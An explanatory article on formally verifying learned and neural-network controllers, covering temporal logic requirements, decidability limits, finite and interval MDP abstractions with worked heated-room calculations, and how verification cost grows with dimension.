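# Formal verification of learned controllers: temporal logic, finite abstraction and barrier certificates in the safety of autonomous systems

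## What it means to verify a learned controller

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists developed it for software whose failure could be dangerous, and engineers later applied it to robots and other machines that move. Learned controllers are harder to verify. A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to its next action. It acquires this mapping through training, so no engineer writes its rules. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual complaints about such networks: they are hard to interpret, often perform poorly in conditions unlike those of their training, and are vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

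*NNV* (2020), which describes a software tool for verifying neural networks, uses a cruise controller as a small example. The network has five layers of 20 units and controls a car ten times a second. On an open road it should hold 30 metres per second, and behind a slower car it should drop back to a safe distance. Each unit outputs the larger of zero and its weighted input, so it is either off or on. The hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, each with its own linear formula for the output. That is too many formulas for anyone to read through, but the safety property to verify is simply that the car never gets too close to the one in front.

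The network and the car form a closed loop, in which each command changes the car's motion and that motion becomes the network's next input. A proof therefore has to cover the whole loop, not just the network, which requires a mathematical description of both the network and the car. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition that tests verification tools on loops of this kind.

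### State, dynamics, disturbance, policy

The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what can happen next. *OVERT* (2021), which presents a verification algorithm for neural network controllers, uses six quantities for cruise control: the position, velocity and acceleration of each of the two cars. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and action. A *disturbance* is an influence on that rule that the controller does not set, such as a gust of wind. A *policy* is the rule for selecting the action, and a learned controller is a policy.

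Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, illustrate all this with a heated room. The state is one number, the temperature T. Outside it is −1 °C, the heater is at 50 °C, and random influences such as weather and occupants enter as noise w, a fresh draw at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With their constants filled in, the dynamics are:

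heater off: T(k+1) = 0.6 T(k) − 0.4 + 0.6 w(k)

heater on: T(k+1) = 0.1 T(k) + 24.6 + 0.6 w(k)

A room at 15 °C goes on average to 8.6 °C in one step with the heater off and to 26.1 °C with it on. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on at the lower edge of a temperature interval and off at the upper edge. Between the edges, the same temperature can occur with the heater on or off, so predicting the next step requires a state that includes both the heater's mode and the temperature. The room is then a *stochastic hybrid system*, a model with continuous quantities, discrete switches of mode and random disturbances. In the general definition, each state and action determine a probability distribution over next states.

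In *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Yin, Gao and Yu (2024) distinguish three kinds of model. In a deterministic model, each action has one outcome. A non-deterministic model lists the possible outcomes of an action without their probabilities, and a stochastic model includes the probabilities. The choice of model determines whether a proof can show that a failure never happens or only that it happens rarely.

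### Why a clean test record is weak evidence

The obvious alternative to proof is to run the controller many times and count failures. Suppose engineers run it 300 times from randomly drawn starting conditions and see no failures. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 1 per cent. The engineers can therefore conclude only that, at 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A controller that fails on average once in 200 runs would pass this test more than one time in five.

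For n clean runs the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting zero complications from new procedures, and credited the formula to Hanley.

The rule requires a lot of testing when the acceptable failure rate is small. RAND researchers applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show at 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This distance is 3 divided by the rate. The RAND report, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes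 hundreds of years to drive that far.

Waymo has since driven roughly that far, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own figures, its cars have 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than comparable human drivers. This is substantial evidence about average performance. But the binomial calculation assumes that the driver never changes, and Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company's software and vehicles keep changing, so earlier versions drove many of those miles. A system that performs well on average can also behave badly in rare situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, days after three of them had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame. Nobody was hurt, but regulators had already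 restricted the freeway service once that year over similar incidents.

Unlike testing, a proof covers all of the infinitely many starting conditions in a set, including those no tester would think to try. However, it applies to a model of the machine rather than the machine itself, and the requirement must be written down exactly.

### Requirements as formulas

The standard language for such requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. An LTL formula is true or false of a *trace*, the sequence of states that one run of the system passes through. A labelling function first tags each state with the basic statements that hold there, such as "the gap is safe" or "the robot is at the dock". Formulas combine these statements with *not*, *and*, *or* and *implies*, and with operators for time. In the definition that Lavaei and colleagues give, two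 temporal operators are basic:

- *next* φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1;
- φ *until* ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, with j no earlier than i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

The rest follow. *Eventually* ψ is short for "true until ψ", and *always* φ means that "not φ" never comes about.

The simplest safety requirement is **always safe**, written □ safe. For the room, it might mean that the temperature stays between two limits at every step. A single unsafe step makes the requirement false.

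A robot that has to reach a target needs a reach-avoid requirement, **safe until target**, which says that the robot must arrive at the target set and that every state before arrival must lie in the safe set. Yin and colleagues instead write reach-avoid as "eventually Goal, and always not Bad". Both formulas require the robot to arrive and to stay safe until then, but only the second requires it to stay safe afterwards. A robot that reaches its charging dock and then rolls down the stairs satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

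Plain LTL counts steps but has no clock. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, and Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it to turn German motorway law into formulas, drawing on the road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Their first rule concerns distance. In words, a car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, but if another vehicle cuts in and spoils the distance, the car has a fixed time from the start of the cut-in to restore it. They set that time to three seconds. Lightly simplified, the formula reads:

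**always** ( same lane **and** other car in front **and not once in the last 3 s** ( cutting in now **and** not cutting in a step earlier ) **implies** safe distance kept )

The inner bracket marks the moment a cut-in begins. The exception is sensible, since without it any reckless driver could put a blameless car in breach of the law. But an implication is true whenever its left side is false, and the left side is false for three seconds after a cut-in begins. During that time the formula places no condition on the gap, so the car may brake, hold its speed or accelerate. If it hit the intruding vehicle after two seconds, the formula would still be true at the moment of impact. A valid proof that a controller always satisfies this rule would not exclude that crash, so another formula has to prohibit collisions.

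There is a second gap, inside the words "safe distance". The Vienna Convention does not clearly define how large a safe distance is, as Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, note, so whoever writes the formula has to decide. Maierhofer and colleagues derive it from a worst case in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the follower, after a reaction time t, does the same:

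safe distance = v² / 2b − u² / 2c + v t

Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and the leader, and b and c are their maximum decelerations. With the paper's values (b = 10 and c = 10.5 metres per second squared, t = 0.3 seconds), two cars travelling at 30 metres per second need about 11 metres between them. *OVERT* uses a different rule for its cruise controller, 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, which requires 52 metres at the same speed. A gap of 20 metres would therefore satisfy the first rule but violate the one in *OVERT*.

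Human drivers often fail to keep even the shorter distance. Of more than 2,500 vehicles in recorded traffic, about 63 per cent followed the rule, and about 37 per cent obeyed all the formalised rules tested together. A controller that provably obeys the law would therefore drive differently from many of the human drivers around it.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same distance rule to a different kind of system, a large language model that plans manoeuvres for a car. It rewrites the rule in a version of LTL for finite traces and checks the model's decisions against the resulting formula, which is separate from the model and has only one reading. The paper argues that putting the traffic rules in the model's prompt instead would invite ambiguous readings and leave compliance to the model's implicit reasoning.

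### The form of a guarantee

With a model and a formula φ in hand, a verifier can aim at a definite statement. Yin and colleagues give the typical probabilistic form as P(closed loop satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − ε. With the starting states and the time span written out, and p for 1 − ε, it becomes:

for every initial state x in a set X₀, P( the closed loop started at x satisfies φ over N steps ) ≥ p

For a non-deterministic model, the statement has no probability term and requires every possible run to satisfy φ, whatever the environment does. Verification tries to prove the statement for a given controller, while synthesis constructs a controller from φ so that the statement holds.

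A safety proof covers only the initial states in X₀. For a cruise controller, *NNV* computed the possible gaps between the cars when the lead car starts at 29 to 30 metres per second, and again when it starts at 24 to 25. In the slower case, the gap fell below the safe distance at some control steps, which a proof for the faster range would not have revealed. The result depends just as much on the model of the cars. The network was trained on a linear model, and its safety performance was significantly worse on a nonlinear one.

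Safety guarantees also differ in how long they last. The requirement in *OVERT* covers only steps 1 to 55, with the lead car braking at a fixed rate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proves cruise control safe with no time limit, using a logic for programs that interact with differential equations. The proof relies on an invariant: the gap is positive and large enough for an emergency brake to prevent a collision. If this holds at the start, and every permitted acceleration preserves it until the next decision, then it holds forever. The 0.1 seconds in the proof is the maximum time between control decisions, not the duration of the guarantee. The proof applies to any network that picks only permitted accelerations.

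Noise can make it impossible to keep a system safe forever, so a value of p means little without the value of N. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so at every step the heated room's temperature has at least some fixed positive probability of jumping out of any bounded comfort zone. The probability of staying inside forever is therefore zero under every policy, although over a day it may be very close to one. Small risks also add up quickly. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a failure probability of one in a million per decision comes to about 3.5 per cent per hour.

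The probability p measures the randomness inside the model, though it is easy to misread as a degree of confidence in the machine. If the model has the wrong friction coefficient, a proof with p = 0.999 is still correct about the model, but the real failure rate may be anything.

### Soundness, completeness and the answer "unknown"

A verification method is *sound* if it never classifies an unsafe system as safe, and *complete* if it proves every safe system safe. Neither property is useful alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "safe" is complete. Falsification searches for a run that violates the requirement. Manganaris and colleagues class it among the methods with weaker guarantees because it is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one does not prove that the system is safe.

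No verification method for hybrid systems in general is sound, complete and guaranteed to finish. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, first presented at a conference in 1995, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) worked out where such a method stops being possible. A hybrid automaton is a graph of modes. Within a mode, real-valued variables change according to that mode's law, and when the condition on an edge holds, the system may jump to another mode and give some variables new values. In one of their examples, the variable is the water level in a tank, which falls at any rate between 2 and 4 centimetres per second or rises at any rate between 1 and 3, depending on a valve. The reachability problem is to decide whether some run leads from an initial state into a given set. When that set contains the unsafe states, this is the basic safety question.

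For some classes of automata, an algorithm can always decide reachability. One such class is timed automata, whose variables are all clocks running at the same constant rate. Another is tank-like automata, provided that a variable gets a fresh value whenever its law changes and that the automaton never compares variables with different laws. These conditions can't be loosened much. If timed automata may also have a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause and resume, no algorithm can decide reachability for all of them.

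The proof uses the two-counter machine, a simple computer whose programs can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. This is enough to carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every one of its programs whether the program ever halts. The paper shows how to turn any such program into an automaton that reaches a particular mode exactly when the program halts. Constructions of this type work because one real number can encode a whole number of any size. For example, if n is stored as 1/2ⁿ, adding one to n means halving the stored value. An algorithm that decided reachability for all stopwatch automata could therefore decide whether any two-counter program halts, which is impossible.

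Mitra concludes in the lecture slides *Reachability analysis* that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for the wider class of tank-like automata without the restrictions. This applies to the class as a whole, and many individual members are easy to verify. A procedure can build up the reachable states one jump or one stretch of motion at a time. It will eventually find an unsafe state if one is reachable, but it may run forever if none is. A tool that must stop and must never call an unsafe system safe will therefore fail to certify some safe systems, and should report "unknown" for them. Nonlinear dynamics and neural networks only make the class larger, so the limit still applies.

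Bounding the time horizon can make the verification question decidable. If the dynamics are piecewise linear, 55 steps of the system with a network of on-off units can be written as a finite, checkable set of linear constraints. The number of on-off combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of units and steps, so a decidable question may require too much computation to answer in practice.

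For stochastic models, a method that returns "unknown" can still give a valid bound on the probability of success. Lavaei and colleagues observe that exact analytical results are difficult to obtain for these systems, if they exist at all, so methods use approximations with guaranteed error bounds or conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. Such a method might prove that a controller succeeds with probability at least 0.90 when the true probability is 0.99. That bound is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the controller meets a requirement of 0.95.

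Three families of methods work within these limits. Finite abstraction replaces the continuous system with a finite-state model, and analyzing that model gives guaranteed bounds for the original. Certificate methods prove the requirement from the values of a function of the state, without computing the system's runs. Reachable-set methods compute, for each moment, a region that contains every state the closed loop can be in, and check whether that region touches the unsafe set.

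## A heated room: replacing a continuous system with a finite one

Room temperature control is a standard test case for tools that build finite abstractions. Its state can be a single number, so a reader can check the arithmetic by hand. Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give a version for the stochastic-models category of the yearly tool competition. With T for the temperature in °C and u for the heater setting, the room follows

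T(k+1) = T(k) − 0.06 (T(k) + 15) + 0.145 u (45 − T(k)) + noise

The first correction is heat lost to the outside, at −15 °C, and the second is heat gained from a heater at 45 °C. In the benchmark, u follows a fixed rule and the noise has an exponential distribution. Suppose instead that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and that a controller chooses at each step between a low setting, u = 0.4, and a high one, u = 0.8. The equation then splits into two:

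low: T(k+1) = 0.882 T(k) + 1.71 + noise

high: T(k+1) = 0.824 T(k) + 4.32 + noise

From 21 °C, the room goes on average to 20.2 °C with the heater on low and to 21.6 °C with it on high. The room must stay in a comfort band from 19 to 23 °C for 10 steps.

Every starting temperature has a best achievable probability of meeting this requirement, but no simple formula gives it. The ten-step probability is an integral over the nine-step probabilities, which are integrals over the eight-step ones, and so on, and each step has to be calculated for infinitely many temperatures. Finite abstraction does the calculation for a finite number of temperatures and bounds the resulting error.

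### Cutting the band into cells

*FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) describes a tool that automates the procedure. The tool divides the safe set into cells, picks a representative point in each, and computes the probability of jumping from that point into every cell. It treats everything outside the safe set as one extra state that the model never leaves, because a room whose temperature has left the band once has already failed.

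Take four cells, each one degree wide, with their midpoints as representatives. From 20.5 °C on the high setting, the next temperature has a mean of 21.21 °C. It lands between 21 and 22 °C if the noise lies between −0.21 and +0.79 °C, which is between −0.42 and +1.58 standard deviations. A normal distribution gives this a probability of about 0.607. The full set of probabilities from the 20–21 cell is:

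| Next temperature | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 °C | 0.6052 | 0.0077 |
| 20–21 °C | 0.3302 | 0.3281 |
| 21–22 °C | 0.0078 | 0.6067 |
| 22–23 °C | 0.0000 | 0.0573 |
| outside the band | 0.0568 | 0.0002 |

Repeating this calculation for the other three cells completes a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a finite model in which the current state and the action determine the probability of each next state.

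### Value iteration

Value iteration finds the best policy for an MDP by working backwards from the end. With no steps left, every cell inside the band has the value 1 and the outside state has the value 0. With k steps left, the value of a cell is

V_k(cell) = max over settings of Σ P(next | cell, setting) × V_{k−1}(next)

With one step left, the 20–21 cell scores 0.9432 on low and 0.9998 on high, so its value is 0.9998. The other cells get 0.9972 (19–20, on high), 0.9996 (21–22, on low) and 0.9981 (22–23, on low). With two steps left, the high setting in the 20–21 cell gives

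0.0077 × 0.9972 + 0.3281 × 0.9998 + 0.6067 × 0.9996 + 0.0573 × 0.9981 ≈ 0.9994

After ten rounds the values lie between 0.992 and 0.996, and the best policy is to use the high setting below 21 °C and the low setting above it.

Taking the minimum instead of the maximum gives the worst policy, which keeps the room in the band with a probability of about 1 per cent or less. In the 21–22 cell, this policy heats the room when three steps or fewer remain but lets it cool when more remain, because the room leaves the band more easily at the cold end.

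Any controller that switches between these two settings, including a neural network, must score between the two extremes in the finite model. A range of 1 to 99 per cent does not help certify a particular network, so a verifier has to examine what the network does in each cell.

### How wrong the finite model can be

The numbers so far apply only to four midpoints. A room at 20.0 °C behaves differently from one at 20.5 °C, but the finite model treats them as the same. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and colleagues bound the resulting error using the *Lipschitz constant* H of the transition density, which describes how likely each next temperature is, given the present one. If two starting temperatures are d degrees apart, their densities differ by at most H × d at every next temperature.

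The true temperature and its cell's representative are at most one cell width δ apart, so the densities they give for the next temperature differ by at most Hδ everywhere. The values being averaged lie between 0 and 1, and are 0 outside the band. If the band has length L, using the representative therefore changes the average by at most HδL in one step.

With k steps left there are two sources of error. One is the new mismatch between the densities, which adds at most HδL. The other is the error already present in the values for k − 1 steps, and averaging cannot make that larger. Taking the maximum over settings cannot either. Each step therefore adds at most HδL, and after N steps

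error ≤ N × δ × H × L

With several state variables, L becomes the volume of the safe set.

For normally distributed noise, *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) gives H = 1/(σ²√(2πe)), the steepest slope of the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, this is about 0.97. The constant for this room is slightly smaller because a one-degree difference in temperature shrinks to 0.88 degrees or less at the next step.

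The error bound is then 10 × δ × 0.97 × 4, or about 39δ. For the four one-degree cells it is about 39, which is useless for a probability. Getting the bound below 0.1 requires roughly 1,550 cells, each about 0.0026 °C wide, and about 2.4 million transition probabilities for each heater setting. If this finer model gave a value of 0.99, we could guarantee that the room can stay in the band with a probability of at least 0.89. Using each cell's midpoint as its representative halves the largest distance from a point to its representative, so about 775 cells would be enough.

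Because of the σ² in the formula, halving the noise quadruples the number of cells needed, even though it makes the room easier to control.

Lavaei and colleagues calculate the bound for a heated room with cells of 0.005 °C and 100 steps. Their version of the constant is already integrated over the next temperature, so it needs no factor for volume. For a fixed policy, the probabilities in the room and in the finite model differ by at most 0.19. For the best policies of the two models, the bound is 8.51, and for a policy computed on the finite model and then used in the room, it is 17.02. These last two bounds are uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. They are so large because the heater setting varies continuously in this example, and in the calculation a change of one unit in that setting can shift the next temperature by 25 degrees.

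Users of such tools sometimes accept large errors. One demonstration of FAUST² keeps a water-cooled room within a band of 0.6 °C for three steps, with a permitted error of 0.5. The tool can also build a non-uniform grid by computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of cells, starting with a coarse grid and splitting cells only where the local error is high. This tends to give the smallest model but takes longer.

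Another approach compares temperatures instead of probabilities. It requires a stable system, in which runs from different starting points converge under the same inputs and noise. For their room, Lavaei and colleagues show that the finite model and the real one stay within 0.5 °C of each other for 100 steps with at least 98 per cent probability. An engineer can then check the finite model against a temperature band 0.5 °C narrower at each end and subtract 0.02 from the resulting probability. Unlike the Lipschitz bound, this error bound does not grow without limit as the noise shrinks.

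### Interval MDPs

The methods above compute the error separately, then combine it with the result. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, observe that this makes the guarantees conservative. An *interval MDP* instead includes the error in the model by giving each transition a lower and an upper probability.

On the high setting, a room between 20 and 21 °C has a mean temperature at the next step of between 20.80 and 21.62 °C. For each target cell, the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching it over this range of means form an interval. That interval contains the true probability for every starting temperature between 20 and 21 °C.

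*Robust value iteration* works like ordinary value iteration, but at each step it assumes the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. To find them, it starts with every probability at its lower limit and hands out the remainder to the states with the lowest values first, filling each to its upper limit. For the 20–21 cell on high, with two steps left, this gives:

| Next temperature | Value with one step left | Probability interval | Least favourable choice |
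|---|---|---|---|
| outside the band | 0 | 0.0001–0.003 | 0.003 |
| 19–20 °C | 0.975 | 0.001–0.055 | 0.055 |
| 22–23 °C | 0.978 | 0.008–0.223 | 0.223 |
| 21–22 °C | 0.993 | 0.336–0.683 | 0.614 |
| 20–21 °C | 0.997 | 0.105–0.601 | 0.105 |

Multiplying the values by the chosen probabilities gives 0.986, compared with 0.9994 for the midpoint model. Over ten steps, heating on high below 21 °C and on low above it keeps the room in the band with probability at least 0.86 from every starting temperature in the band. This guarantee needs no further correction and uses only four cells. The Lipschitz bound needs hundreds of cells for a similar result because it assumes that the density changes at its steepest rate across the whole band.

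Even so, the intervals are too pessimistic, because they allow combinations of probabilities that no starting temperature can produce. The 19–20 cell has a probability of 0.055 only if the room starts at 20.0 °C, and the 22–23 cell has a probability of 0.223 only if it starts at 21.0 °C, but the interval MDP allows both at once. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example with two state variables in which the intervals allow two regions to both have probability zero, although the real system lands in one or the other at least a fifth of the time.

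They address this by using information about groups of cells. One of their models adds probability limits for whole groups. In another, the set-valued MDP, the system moves to a group with a fixed probability, and the calculation then uses the worst cell in that group. They prove that, for the same partition, the set-valued MDP gives tighter guarantees than an interval MDP, and its calculations need no linear programming.

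When a tool computes both a lower and an upper bound, the gap between them also measures how much uncertainty its grid leaves. In the 2025 competition, the tool IntervalMDP.jl divided the state space of a noisy two-variable oscillator into 2,500 cells. Its best lower bound on the probability of staying safe was 47 per cent, and the two bounds were on average 64 percentage points apart. For a robot that had to reach a target in the plane, 441 cells were enough for an average lower bound of 99.99 per cent.

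### Requirements that need memory

Staying in a band is a simple requirement, because the present temperature is enough to tell whether the room is still safe. Suppose instead that the room must first warm to at least 22 °C and later cool to below 20 °C, without leaving the band on the way. In temporal logic:

in band **until** ( warm **and** ( in band **until** cool ) )

At 21 °C, the correct control action depends on whether the room has already been warm. This is tracked by an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many locations that reads the labels of the states one by one and changes location according to fixed rules. The automaton for this formula has four locations: waiting for warmth, waiting for cooling, done and failed. Lavaei and colleagues explain that such an automaton exists for every formula in co-safe LTL, a class of formulas that a finite stretch of a run can satisfy.

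Combining the automaton with the abstraction gives a *product*, in which each state is a pair such as "20–21 °C, waiting for cooling". With four cells, one outside state and four locations, there are 20 pairs. A move from the 21–22 cell to the 22–23 cell also takes the automaton from "waiting for warmth" to "waiting for cooling". The probabilities don't change, because the automaton adds no randomness.

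Satisfying the formula now means reaching any pair marked "done". Value iteration can compute the probability of this as before, with those pairs given the value 1. In the 20–21 cell, the best setting is high until the room has warmed up enough, and low afterwards. The finished controller must therefore track the automaton's location as well as measure the temperature.

Cell boundaries have to line up with the boundaries between labels. A cell from 21.5 to 22.5 °C would be partly warm and partly not, so a method that gives guarantees could not count it as warm. In the 2025 competition, IntervalMDP.jl ran for about 30 hours on a model of a vehicle with seven state variables and certified a probability of zero, because no cell lay entirely inside the target.

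Formulas about runs that never end, such as "always eventually warm", need a different kind of automaton, the *Büchi automaton*, which accepts a run if it visits an accepting location infinitely often. Some of these automata must be nondeterministic, meaning that they can have several possible moves for the same input. For "eventually always above 21 °C", for example, the automaton may switch at any step to an accepting location where it can stay only while the room is above 21 °C. It accepts the run if switching at some step lets it stay there forever.

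In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) work out when such guesses are safe in an interval MDP. They treat the probabilities as chosen by an opponent called nature. If every transition that can occur has a lower limit above zero, nature cannot remove any of them, and the automata already used for ordinary MDPs are sufficient. If a transition's lower limit is zero and its upper limit is not, nature can remove it, and the method needs an automaton that can settle each guess from the past alone, whatever nature does next.

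The heated room belongs to the easier class because normally distributed noise can move the room from any temperature to any cell with positive probability. Gracia and Lahijanian's example has bounded noise and lower probability limits of zero, so it belongs to the harder class.

### Constructing a policy or checking a given one

Value iteration on the room produced a policy as well as a probability. Computing a policy this way is called synthesis. The resulting controller contains no neural network. It measures the temperature, finds the matching cell in a short table, and applies the setting listed there.

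Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, also synthesise the controller, but their systems do contain a neural network, which serves as the model of the machine. Engineers might use such a model when the physics is complicated or partly unknown. They enclose the network's output between simpler functions, build an interval MDP from these and compute the best policy for a temporal logic formula. They report useful guarantees for networks with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons per layer.

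When verifying a learned controller, the policy is fixed, so value iteration no longer takes a maximum over settings. However, the network receives the exact temperature and its output may vary within a cell, so the verifier has to bound that output over the whole cell.

Suppose a network can choose any heater setting, and we have proved that its output lies between 0.7 and 0.8 everywhere in the 20–21 °C cell. The next mean temperature then lies between 20.44 and 21.62 °C. With the setting fixed at 0.8, the lower end of the range was 20.80 °C. The wider range produces wider probability intervals, and robust value iteration then uses these intervals.

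Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this kind of verification to networks that choose their actions at random. The network scores each action, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. In their model only this choice is random, and the machine responds predictably to the chosen action.

For each cell, Bacci and Parker write the network as a set of linear constraints that includes, for each unit, a whole-number variable that records whether the unit is on or off. An optimiser then finds each action's highest and lowest possible scores in the cell, which give limits on the action's probability. If the limits are too far apart, the program splits the cell and repeats the calculation. It samples the network at 1,000 points to choose where to split, but the final limits come only from the optimiser.

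The result is an upper limit on the probability of failure, and it depends heavily on the shape and size of the cells. In one test, a policy must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The limit was 0.63 with rectangular cells and zero with octagonal ones, so the whole 0.63 came from the abstraction.

In a cruise control test over seven steps, the proven upper bound on the probability of a collision ranged from 0.62 to 0.031. The 0.62 bound took 29 minutes to compute using an interval MDP with 3,776 states, while the 0.031 bound took about two and a half hours and used 16,899 states. Both tests used small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units.

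The third test was an inverted pendulum, a pole the controller must balance upright. Its motion is strongly nonlinear, and Bacci and Parker could check only six steps, over which the probability of failure was at most 0.057. The horizons in these tests were typically the longest they could check within three hours. Building the abstraction took most of that time, and value iteration took little.

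## A building with many rooms: why the cost grows with dimension

The state of a ten-room building is a list of ten temperatures. To extend the one-room method, an engineer could divide each room's comfort band into cells and treat every combination of one cell from each room as a state of the finite model. One room needed about 1,550 cells to bring the Lipschitz error bound below 0.1. Ten rooms with 1,550 cells each have 1,550¹⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10³¹, which is too many for any computer to list. Engineers call the number of state variables the *dimension* of a system and this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

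### Cells, transitions and error bounds

The number of transition probabilities grows even faster, from 2.4 million per heater setting for one room to about 6 × 10⁶³ for ten. Ten heaters with two settings each have 1,024 joint settings, and each joint setting has its own set of probabilities. Transitions can fill a computer's memory even when there are few cells. In their report on the 2025 tool competition, Abate and colleagues describe a patrol robot with two state variables, 1,681 cells and 441 possible inputs. Excluding the target and the obstacle leaves 1,583 cells, which gives 1.1 billion combinations of cell, input and next cell. At eight bytes each, these take up 8.84 gigabytes, which matches the reported size of the robot's transition matrices.

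Solving such a model takes at least as long as reading it. *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* proves that even a randomised algorithm needs time at least proportional to the number of transitions to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. The bound is lower if the transition probabilities are stored in certain data structures.

The error bound, N × δ × H × L, also gets worse. For ten rooms, each with a 4 °C band, the volume L is 4¹⁰, about a million. The constant H falls from 0.97 to about 0.13, because the same total probability spreads over more dimensions, but this offsets little of the increase. The largest distance inside a cell, δ, also grows, since the diagonal of a ten-dimensional cube is √10 times its width. Over ten steps (N = 10), the bound is about 4.2 million times the cell width in degrees. With 1,550 cells per room,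 that is about 11,000, although the error itself cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound below 0.1 would take roughly 170 million cells per room, or 2 × 10⁸² cells in all.

Interval MDPs avoid this formula, but their probability bounds also loosen as the dimension grows. Some methods build the intervals from boxes, each containing every possible next state for one cell and one range of noise. Only boxes that lie entirely inside a target cell add to its lower probability limit. If a box is half as wide as a cell and lands at random relative to the grid, it fits within one cell along a single axis half the time, but along all ten axes only once in 1,024 times, so most lower limits fall to zero.

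In the competition's building benchmark, the tool IntervalMDP.jl had to find a controller that keeps certain temperatures within 0.5 °C of 20 °C for six steps. On a model with four state variables, it used 1,225 cells and finished in under a second, and its best lower bound on the probability of success was 8 per cent. On a model with seven, it used 4.9 million cells and ran for over two hours, but the lower bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ everywhere, which is practically no guarantee. That grid had only 8 to 15 cells along each axis. Doubling the resolution along every axis would multiply the number of cells by 128.

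### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the growth

Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) proved in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* that grids are not wasteful for a broad class of problems. Dynamic programming is the general name for backward calculations such as value iteration.

In their setting, the state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1 and the action of m such numbers. Every step has a cost, and a cost k steps ahead counts with weight αᵏ, where the discount factor α is below 1. The task is to compute the lowest achievable expected total cost from every starting state, with an error of at most ε. The algorithm knows how fast the costs and transition densities can change, because it has a Lipschitz constant for them. Beyond that, it can only query their values at points of its choice. A query about the density names a next state, a present state and an action, which takes 2n + m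 numbers. In the worst case, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to

( 1 / ((1 − α) ε) )^(2n + m)

The proof divides the space of possible queries into 1/δ^(2n+m) cubes of width δ. If the algorithm makes fewer than about a quarter as many queries as there are cubes, many cubes contain no query. An adversary changes the density only inside those cubes, raising it slightly where the next state has a low cost and lowering it by the same amount where the cost is high. The probabilities still add up to 1 and the density is still smooth enough. Every query returns the same value as before, so the algorithm returns the same output for the original problem and the altered one. But the true costs of the two problems differ by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α). One output can be within ε of both only if that difference is at most 2ε, so δ must be of the order of (1 − α)ε or smaller.

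For one room with one continuously adjustable heater, the exponent is 3, and halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 8. For ten rooms with ten heaters, the exponent is 30 and the factor is about a billion. Verifying a fixed controller is easier because there is no action to choose. The exponent drops to 2n, but for ten rooms that is 20, and the factor is still about a million.

Grid methods known at the time already achieved this order of growth, so no algorithm can improve on them across the whole class by more than a constant factor. The formula above assumes that the system mixes, which means that some set of next states remains possible from every state under every action. Without mixing, (1 − α) becomes (1 − α)². *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control* (Chow and Tsitsiklis, 1988) presents a method that starts on a coarse grid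 and moves to finer ones. With mixing, the method's total arithmetic also matches the lower bound.

The theorem is about discounted costs over unlimited time, so it does not directly cover the probability that a room stays in its band for ten steps. In one version, the process can stop at random, much as a run ends when a room leaves its band, and the exponent is the same. Chow and Tsitsiklis also wrote in the 1989 paper that the bounds carry over to computing a near-optimal policy. In their *Errata* (2007), they wrote that this is most likely true but that their short argument does not establish it.

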